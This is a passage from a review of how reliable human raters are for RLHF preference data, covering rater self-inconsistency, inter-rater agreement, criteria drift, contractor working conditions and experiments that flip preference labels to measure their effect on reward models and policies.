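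Raters can also fail to recognise their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer instead of the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". The results suggest that asking raters to justify their labels is a poor way to catch mistakes. They don't show that the original choices were careless, and because the explanation page showed only one answer, the experiment was partly a test of memory.

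### The same request in different words

The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, one prompt should score higher, so a difference in scores can be sensible. For example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks the same about teenagers. The remaining three pairs test consistency better because both prompts make the same request in different words. In these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%.

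| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters changed their scores by about as much on the app as on the reactor. On the app, the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, as random error should, but on the reactor the average score fell by 15 points. Collecting more ratings would not remove a shift like that, and a model trained on the scores could learn that one phrasing is safer than the other.

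Whether the shift is an error depends on whether the two reactor prompts are equivalent. The first is about how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend, but a careful reader might find the first somewhat more worrying. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and there were only three pairs, so one debatable decision matters a lot.

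### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts in the PluriHarms dataset by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation within random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

They then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Each half supplied about 7,500 ratings, so purely random errors would have left the two averages close. The gap is evidence of a systematic difference, which means the average harm score depends on which kind of rater a project recruits.

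The difference can also change majority votes. In a simulation of a small labelling project, the researchers drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority for 18.6% of prompts. If the errors were purely random, both halves should usually reach the same verdict as the full group, except on close calls.

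The 18.6% figure seems too high, though. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when only the consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent ones did. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to add two separate comparisons. PluriHarms also has an unusual number of close calls, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Some verdicts would probably have changed if the researchers had dropped half the raters at random, but they don't report that comparison.

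More seriously, the ratio compares scores for different prompts. Suppose one rater gives 80 to each of five prompts about self-harm, while another gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts range from a request for safety advice to a request for a method. Even if both raters repeated their scores exactly when asked again, the second would have a higher ratio and a lower average, and so would look inconsistent and permissive. This could easily have happened, because Li and colleagues built their prompts to run from benign to harmful. The 13-point gap shows that two groups of raters judge harm differently, but not which group is wrong.

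Removing a few bad raters is unlikely to fix the problem. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted a rater's ratio, and the ratio varied more between themes than between people.

### How often different raters agree

It is much easier to measure whether raters agree with each other than whether a rater agrees with themselves. Agreement between raters has been modest since the early preference datasets. Wu reports that in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, researchers and raters chose the same answer 63% of the time. Wu's participants matched that dataset's labels on only 56% of pairs, compared with about half expected from guessing.

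Raters still disagree often in newer datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even when cases where everyone's preference was slight are left out. The kappa values were 0.27 and 0.39 respectively, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

How researchers count ties can make the same raters look reliable or unreliable. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a pair a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person chose a winner and the other called a tie.

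Agreement also varies greatly by task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters, to compare 14 studies in which people labelled texts. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with better agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. Human raters can evidently be very consistent when they share a clear idea of what they are scoring. Nine raters who scored 300 model answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another.

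In a noise audit, several people judge the same items so that researchers can measure how much their judgments vary and why. One such audit found disagreement even about common sense. It asked crowd workers whether 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", were plausible, with five workers judging each sentence. They were unanimous on 1,249 sentences, split four to one on 497 and three to two on 254. For example, they disagreed about whether a dog can plausibly play volleyball.

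Most of this variation came from different workers accepting different sentences, not from some workers saying "plausible" more often than others. The pattern was similar in a laboratory version, in which six raters answered over 2,000 questions about everyday situations such as camping and dental cleaning.

The audit also showed that ChatGPT scored lower when human raters disagreed. Its answers matched the majority on 95% of a sample of sentences where raters were unanimous, but on only 70% of those where they split three to two. Against the benchmark's published answer key, it scored 76% on the same split sentences. The benchmark came with only that answer key, so its users couldn't tell which sentences had divided the raters.

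### Doctors and psychiatrists

Experts also disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians would disagree on about 35% of cases by chance, so kappa is a little below 0.4.

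Differences in how strict these physicians were, measured by their overall pass rates, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being judged explained another 15.8% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to day-to-day inconsistency, but it must also include real differences in the quality of the answers, since a good answer will meet criteria that a bad one fails.

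They also found a cause of disagreement that developers could address. When a question left out important context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Questions that medicine has not settled caused no extra disagreement. Physicians can apparently agree on whether an answer handles real uncertainty well, but have more trouble when they must guess what the patient meant. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

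In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded the same answers to Chinese medical questions. The two groups generally agreed, but they agreed less on plausible answers that left out something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 answers to people describing mental health problems. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rubric's factors, below the 0.40 that the researchers cite as the usual minimum. Intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the raters. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and highest on ADHD.

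Much of the disagreement was systematic. Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to cultural background. Averaging their scores would produce a score none of them would defend. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are in the profession, but their disagreement shows that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee consistent scores.

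More specific criteria may help raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters reached substantial agreement using criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists helped write for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters were not clinical experts, so their agreement doesn't show that their labels are as good as a psychiatrist's.

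### When disagreement is useful information

Much of the disagreement in preference data, as noted earlier, seems to be legitimate. When Zhang and colleagues examined why raters had preferred opposite answers, they found errors in the answers, such as made-up facts, in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Length was a factor in 38% and 44%. In MultiPref, 20% involved two answers that both declined the request, where raters disagreed about how a chatbot should refuse. (A case could have several causes.)

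Sometimes raters disagree only because the task makes them pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers as acceptable or unacceptable. A person asked when the country became independent could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts at least two answers won majority approval. A system that kept only the most popular answer would treat the others as inferior.

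The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-approved answers is weaker evidence of a "hidden consensus" than it sounds. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would conceal, but it doesn't show that they agree on which ones.

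Whether a disagreement is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own because they represent the people the system will affect.

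OpenAI gave the InstructGPT raters the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used agreement with their own labels to select raters. If such a rater disagrees with the designers, the designers can overrule the label. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under evidence, because its researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", in which a developer decides explicitly which groups' judgments a model should reflect, and in what proportions.

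In the headache question from earlier, three raters preferred the cautious answer and the fourth preferred the brief one. What that split means depends on the raters' role. If they were applying a developer's preference for caution on medical questions, the fourth rater was wrong. If they were giving evidence about whether the two drugs are safe together, someone should check the pharmacology, since a majority can be mistaken. If the developer wanted to know what the public prefers, the three-to-one split is the finding, and recording only the winning answer would lose it. If the raters had the authority to decide, the fourth rater's vote was legitimate, even though the majority chose the other answer.

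Coyne concludes that agreement between raters is a fair test of quality when they extend the designers' judgment or give evidence about facts. It is a poor test when they report a population's views or exercise authority, because there is then no reason to expect them to agree. Coyne doesn't discuss raters who contradict themselves, but the same reasoning can be applied to them:

| Kind of disagreement | Extending designers' judgment | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public views | Authority |
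|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rater disagrees with the designers | Fault | Reason to check who is right | Not a fault | Not a fault |
| Raters hold different values | Fault if the designers have taken a position | Fault if it distorts their view of the facts | Information to keep | Votes to count fairly |
| A rater scores the same answer 10, then 100 | Fault | Fault | Fault, unless views really changed | Fault, unless the rater reconsidered |
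| Equivalent wording shifts many scores | Fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |

The psychiatrists' disagreement belongs in the second row. A developer who wants them to apply company policy should tell them which approach to take. Finding out which answers prevent harm requires evidence about what happens to patients, because the psychiatrists' scores alone can't show that.

Developers often don't tell raters whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the public's. For example, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose standards to use. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain the low agreement in many preference datasets.

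### The limits of repeated ratings

Repeated ratings can show how much random error a rater makes, if researchers choose the repeats in advance and count both matching and differing scores. Rewording a prompt can reveal a phrase that pushes many raters in the same direction. Neither method can detect a bias that a rater applies every time, so each of the three psychiatrists could have passed both tests and still disagreed with the others about suicide.

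These studies also can't show what happens to a model trained on the ratings. PRISM and PluriHarms record scores, while most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 another might still prefer it to a worse answer on both days, and then the training label wouldn't change. PluriHarms differs further from reward-model training because its raters judged users' prompts and never saw an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before refining how to combine them. But they didn't train a reward model on these data, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would improve one.

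## Changing instructions and uneven use of rubrics

Developers revise their guidelines, and raters revise their own idea of a good answer as they read more answers, sometimes without noticing. As a result, the same question often means something different the second time a rater sees it, which makes repeating it an unfair test of the rater's consistency.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this second kind of change "criteria drift". They watched nine people try out EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. All nine had experience building products with language models and had volunteered in response to a Twitter post. They judged outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had listed up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each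 of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and see whether EvalGen's checks matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they went, adding new ones when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes and reinterpreting existing ones. Two, for example, began by requiring every listed entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require it of only most entities. An output in which two of the three entities were proper nouns would have been bad at the start of the session and good by the end, even though the criterion's name stayed the same.

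Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. All of them wanted to ban hashtags. One thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all. Another accepted Nike in the list as long as the # symbol was removed. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which searched for the symbol, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. A third participant, who was unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

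Several participants went back and corrected earlier marks. Another twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues say this may be good labelling practice but doesn't help align the checks with what the person wants. Marking this way would also mislead anyone who measured reliability by having raters mark the same items again, because a rater who keeps applying a standard they no longer believe in looks more consistent than one who has learned something and changed their marks.

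The order in which outputs are graded affects how much drift distorts a comparison. Suppose a team grades its old model's outputs in the morning and its new model's in the afternoon, and relaxes a criterion in between. The new model will look better even if its outputs are no better. If the team had shuffled the outputs, the change would have affected both models about equally, and the comparison would have been much fairer.

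Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new prompt or model would produce different outputs. They compare their participants to teachers who adjust a rubric partway through grading a pile of assignments. Teachers can go back and regrade the earlier assignments, but a company with thousands of stored labels may not redo the earlier ones.

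The study shows that experienced people can change their standards in under an hour. It doesn't show how much this alters a dataset, because the researchers didn't count how many marks would have been different under the final criteria. When asked whether EvalGen's checks matched their marks, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The main reason for low confidence was that people were still unsure of their own criteria.

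### Better judgment or a reaction to the outputs

Raters who change their criteria after reading some answers may have come to understand the task better, or they may just have been influenced by what they read. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian or a tutor wrote criteria for chatbot answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three answers to it. The prompts included a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease and a request for a hint on an algebra problem.

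The experts wrote about as many criteria after reading the answers as before, but on different subjects:

| Experts | Subject of the criteria | Average number from the prompt alone | Average number added or revised after reading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians | Whether the answer is easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians | Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
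| Dietitians | Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Maths teachers | Visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 |

Some of the additions look like better judgment. After reading an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets, one dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. The rule would have been just as sensible beforehand, but the dietitian thought of it only after seeing a bad answer. Other additions look more like imitation. One answer opened by stating that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then required answers to give their verdict "right away".

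Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is a response to the particular answers people saw. They compare such a response to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of a general pattern. Their study can't separate the two, because no group wrote a second list of criteria without seeing any answers. Some additions may have come from thinking for another 15 minutes. The decreases in the table are also hard to interpret, because a dietitian who had already required follow-up questions had no reason to add that criterion again. The increases from zero are better evidence that people thought of new subjects because of the answers they saw.

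One way to tell the two apart would be to apply the later criteria to answers from a different model. A ban on harmful diets should still catch mistakes, but a rule copied from one model's layout might only reward answers that resemble that model's. If many criteria were of the second kind, a reward model trained on the resulting ratings would tend to favour answers written like those of existing chatbots.

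The two studies lead to different advice. The two EvalGen users who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found doing so very useful, and another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, so that professional standards come first. A project could do both by having experts write criteria, read some outputs, revise the criteria and regrade everything under the final version. Regrading takes the most work, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to skip it.

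In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tried to make regrading easier. They first watched 12 people experienced with AI judges refine a model's scores for essays, job applications and other texts. The participants also discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. They struggled to control the effects of their changes. One wanted to correct a few scores, but the model rescored everything.

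The researchers then built Attune, in which a language model compares texts in pairs, assigns scores, and derives written criteria and rules that the user can edit. In tests on three tasks, it was more accurate than a model with an ordinary scoring prompt. Attune uses the user's corrections as constraints when it rescores the texts, which helps keep old and new standards from mixing in the model's scores. The standards can still mix in the user's own scores, which are used to check Attune and stay in place as the rules change. A doctor who rated a patient's injuries as a 3 and later changed the rule behind that rating would have to remember to correct the rating.

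### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that set rules

Raters have more room to reinterpret a criterion when nobody has told them whose standard to apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guidelines. With descriptive guidelines, the developer asks raters for their own views to learn what different people think. With prescriptive guidelines, the developer sets out one reading and asks raters to apply it even if they disagree.

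A descriptive question about the two answers on taking paracetamol after ibuprofen might be "Which answer would you rather receive?" A prescriptive guideline might tell raters to prefer the answer that mentions the main risks before saying yes. Under that guideline, B is correct, and a rater who picks A has either made a mistake or found the guideline unclear.

Röttger and colleagues had people label social media posts that might be hateful. People given detailed prescriptive guidelines agreed with one another far more than people asked for their personal opinion. The two groups were answering different questions, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that the first group's labels were better.

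When a developer revises a prescriptive rule, every label made under the old version may be out of date, and the most careful raters' labels will match the old rule most closely. A descriptive question can stay the same for years, but the answers may change as public opinion changes or as the project recruits different people.

Röttger and colleagues advise developers to choose one approach explicitly. If the guidelines mix the two, some raters will apply what they take to be the company's rule while others give their own opinion, and the labels won't show which raters did which. Models trained on labels collected by asking raters different questions can also classify the same text differently.

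### Instructions at work

Most of what outsiders know about commercial rating projects comes from leaked documents and interviews with workers. These sources show how people make ratings, but rarely what a model learned from those ratings. Many raters don't know whose model they are helping to train.

The most detailed recent account is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. The article, published by the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. Contractors read a prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. According to one guide, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".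 Contractors also have to discourage sycophancy and answers in which ChatGPT describes itself as if it were human.

These instructions are meant to be prescriptive, since OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave in a particular way. But the word "appropriately" leaves an important decision to the rater. If a user asks whether they are right to be angry with a friend, one rater might reward a sympathetic answer for its warmth while another marks it down as sycophantic, and both could cite the guidelines in support.

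The written summaries could help OpenAI investigate such disagreements. If two raters summarised the request differently, they may have read the prompt differently. If their summaries match, they probably disagree about the answer. Physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed more often when a question left out important context. In its reply to 404 Media, which was about privacy, OpenAI said it uses a model to remove personal information before contractors see the prompts, and acknowledged that some sensitive details can get through.

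Several people often work on a rubric before anyone uses it to judge an answer. For a feature in *The Verge* (published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026), Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, many of them recruited by Mercor, a company that has supplied training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Some wrote rubrics, others graded the rubrics, and others used them to judge chatbot answers or write an ideal answer. Managers called the customer only "the client", and contracts barred workers who guessed its identity from telling even their colleagues.

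If the person who writes a rubric misunderstands what the client wants, everyone who uses it may repeat the mistake. A second person checking the rubric might catch the error, but only if they understand its purpose better than the writer does.

Nearly all of Dzieza's interviewees said that as projects went on, requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank. The limit for one retail specialist's task fell from eight hours to five, then three and a half. Another worker, whom Dzieza calls Chris, tried to appear faster by turning off the time-tracking software while reading the instructions, and kept working unpaid after the time ran out. Managers who looked at those records would have underestimated how long it takes to read the instructions and do the task properly, and might have shortened the limit again. The data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and prevent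 cheating.

Projects also changed quickly. A worker called Katya joined a Mercor project to write model answers and rubrics, but it paused two days later and then closed. Katya signed the contract for the next project 45 minutes before its introductory Zoom meeting, then worked until too tired to continue. A screenwriter named Fowler, whose essay Longreads excerpted, went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told the essay's publisher that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

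*I Work in Hollywood*, which appears to be the same essay, describes a project in which raters graded conversations from 1 to 5 and justified each grade, using a "bible" that set out how the chatbot should respond. Five people sat in a Zoom room all day to advise anyone who was confused. This is a sensible way to handle cases that the written rules don't cover. But unless someone adds the advice to the guidelines, it reaches only the people in the room, and a rater who asks the same question the next day might get a different answer.

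Google's raters have described similar time pressure. In a *Guardian* report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), one worker said the limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15 after six months. The worker then had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, and came to doubt the quality of the ratings. In 2023, a contract worker for Appen, another supplier, warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

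Halving the time raters have could introduce systematic errors as well as random ones. A rater who can't check every claim may judge an answer by what is quick to assess, such as how confident or well organised it looks. Many raters would take the same shortcuts, so their errors would not cancel out. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same answers to raters with different time limits.

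The broadest evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union that represents workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a group that campaigns on the tech industry. In 2025, they surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those whose tasks had an estimated time felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics, and some interviewees were frustrated that they couldn't give detailed feedback on a chatbot's answers.

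The survey probably overstates how common these problems are. The organisers circulated it on social media and through worker networks, which are likely to attract people with grievances, and the respondents' jobs ranged from content writing to rating search results. Still, the respondents worked for 28 suppliers, so the complaints don't come from a single badly run project. The median respondent had been with their employer for only a year. With that much turnover, few people on a project may remember how raters interpreted an earlier version of the guidelines.

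### Raters who use AI

Some raters have responded to the pressure by using chatbots for part of their work. The retail specialist whose time limit kept shrinking had to write requests that AI models would answer incorrectly. With the tracking software turned off, the specialist asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they would get it wrong, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

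Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had recruited two of the three, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

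Cox also obtained instructions for the people who review raters' work. Reviewers must look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, and judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one sign. They may not use AI detection tools, which the instructions call unreliable, or any other AI tool, including Grammarly. They also may not tell raters why they suspect AI use, because raters who know the signs could hide them.

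Keeping the reasons secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for an honest rater with a fast, repetitive style to answer the accusation. These checks only establish who did the work, so a rater who writes every word but misunderstands "appropriately warm" would pass them.

Raters' use of AI does the most damage when their chatbots share a bias. Suppose human raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time, while a popular chatbot chooses it 80% of the time. If a fifth of the raters copy the chatbot, the longer answer will win 56% of comparisons. These raters will also agree with one another unusually often, so a company that measures quality by agreement could mistake them for its best workers. None of the reporting shows how often this happens or how much it has affected any model.

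A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random without reading them or deliberately chose the worst one as sabotage. The contractor doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too, which is probably right for a large project. If 80% of honest raters prefer answer A and a tenth of the workforce chooses at random, A's share falls to 77%. If that tenth instead reverses its honest choices, the share falls to 74%. On a specialist project with only three raters, one saboteur who reversed every choice would lower it to 60%.

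## Experiments that put known errors into training data

Nobody knows for certain which labels in real ratings are wrong, so researchers can add errors themselves. They take a dataset they treat as correct, corrupt a known share of its labels, and compare a model trained on the result with one trained on the original labels. If the models differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, the added errors caused the difference.

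Most researchers corrupt preference data by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol, meant to represent human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps imitate accidental errors well, but they are a poor imitation of subjective judgments, which a rater would probably repeat on similar answers.

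### Two studies from 2024

Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. Flipping labels made little difference until 30–40% were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy on held-out comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept the least, while every model trained on UltraFeedback or the LMSYS chatbot comparisons kept at least 92%.

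Because the models' predictions drifted towards 50%, their confidence came closer to their actual accuracy. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the two fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They studied language models with 770 million parameters that either summarised Reddit posts or answered users as a helpful assistant. A reward model with 11 billion parameters chose between pairs of outputs. The researchers treated its choices as correct, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of them.

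They then trained each policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured the win rate, or how often the perfect rater scored the trained policy's answer above one from the policy before this training. They warned that 10 percentage points of extra noise could lower the win rate by 30 points.

### Why the results look so different

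Much of the conflict disappears when the two studies are compared at the same noise rates. Gao and colleagues found steep losses, of 20–30 points for every 10 points of noise, only when more than 40% of labels were wrong. Below 30%, the same increase in noise caused a loss of less than 10 points. The reward models in the other study also held up until 30–40% noise. But the steep figure has been cited without this range. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites it as a general reason to worry about flipped labels.

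The way each study reports its results makes the gap look larger. A percentage of peak accuracy looks reassuring partly because guessing scores well on it. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70% and it keeps 79% of that, it is right 55% of the time. A coin toss, which is right 50% of the time, would keep 71%.

More importantly, the two studies measured different things. A reward model gets full credit for ranking the better answer first, by any margin. A policy also depends on the size of the margin, which shrinks as labels become noisier. The earlier formula for an optimised policy also describes DPO, if the data are unlimited and the policy can take any form. The settings Gao and colleagues used correspond to an optimisation strength of 2, which squares the odds in the labels. Their perfect rater always prefers the better answer, so flipping 20% of labels leaves 80% in its favour. If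 the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer, the results are:

| Labels flipped | Score difference | Better answer ranked first? | Policy's chance of giving the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | Yes | 99% |
| 20% | 1.39 | Yes | 94% |
| 30% | 0.85 | Yes | 84% |
| 40% | 0.41 | Yes | 69% |
| 45% | 0.20 | Yes | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | No | 50% |

The policy loses 5 points when noise rises from 10% to 20%, and 19 points when it rises from 40% to 50%. This is an idealised calculation for a single pair, so it shouldn't match the measured win rates exactly, but both curves bend at the same noise level. A reward model can therefore look robust to noise even when a policy produced from the same labels looks fragile.

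If shrinking margins are the problem, a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting policy should make things worse, because it shrinks the policy's response further. Gao and colleagues found that a heavier penalty generally didn't help and sometimes did harm. Filtering out low-confidence comparisons worked better, at least for some types of noise.

A theoretical paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), supports the same explanation for policies trained with a separate reward model. It proves that when a reward model gives a policy's answers very similar scores, the policy improves slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks those answers. Noise makes scores more similar. In the table, the gap between scores shrinks as noise rises from 10% to 30%. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the variance of the scores would fall to about 15% of its value at 10%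 noise. However, some training algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, which would undo a uniform shrinkage.

Another experiment shows that wrong labels can distort a model's margins without lowering its accuracy. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with extra labels saying which of two preferences was stronger. As they flipped more of these labels, the model's margins matched the true ones less and less. One version of the method didn't lose accuracy on familiar data even when half the extra labels were flipped, which made them random.

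Accuracy also doesn't measure how large a reward model's mistakes are. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on which answer won and another on how strongly raters preferred it. On the same benchmark, the first made 433 ranking errors and the second made 282. The average size of an error, measured as how far the model scored the worse answer above the better one, fell much more, from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of that drop may only reflect a change of scale, because the two methods may not spread their scores equally widely. Dividing each error by the spread of that model's scores would make the comparison fair.

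### From the reward model to the policy

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model and then a policy on the same corrupted labels, which neither of the 2024 studies did. They flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and compared ordinary training with their own method, which ignores labels that clash with those of similar answers. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the method cut the reward model's squared error from 0.089 to 0.057.

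The researchers then used each reward model to train two policies and tested whether the policies refused harmful requests. The better reward model raised safety scores by between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on the policy and the test. A 36% reduction in the reward model's error therefore led to a fairly small improvement in behaviour. But the policies trained for only 20 steps, and longer training might have widened the gap. The researchers didn't report results for a policy trained with clean labels, so the full effect of the flipped labels is unknown.

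This study also included much larger models than the others. For reward models built on the Qwen2.5 family, error under ordinary training fell only from 0.087 at 7 billion parameters to 0.078 at 72 billion, and the pattern was similar for LLaMA2. Increasing model size alone didn't remove the effect of the noise. However, the researchers kept the large models frozen and trained only a small network on top, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a fully trained 72-billion-parameter model would memorise wrong labels.

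Another weakness of Pan and colleagues' main tests is that the features came from an existing reward model, FsfairX. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), that model's training data came from a collection that includes all three of the datasets Pan and colleagues corrupted. The features may therefore have already reflected the original labels, which would make the added noise look less harmful than it is.

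### Errors that depend on the question

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, as did Gao and colleagues in one of their three conditions, so the type of noise can't explain why the two studies differ. The type of noise could still matter with real raters, who are more likely to disagree about some questions than others.

In their second condition, Gao and colleagues made errors more common on pairs of answers that were close in quality. In the third, they added random error from a bell-shaped distribution to each answer's score, to imitate a reward model that has learned imperfectly. At the same overall noise rate, all three types of noise did about the same harm.

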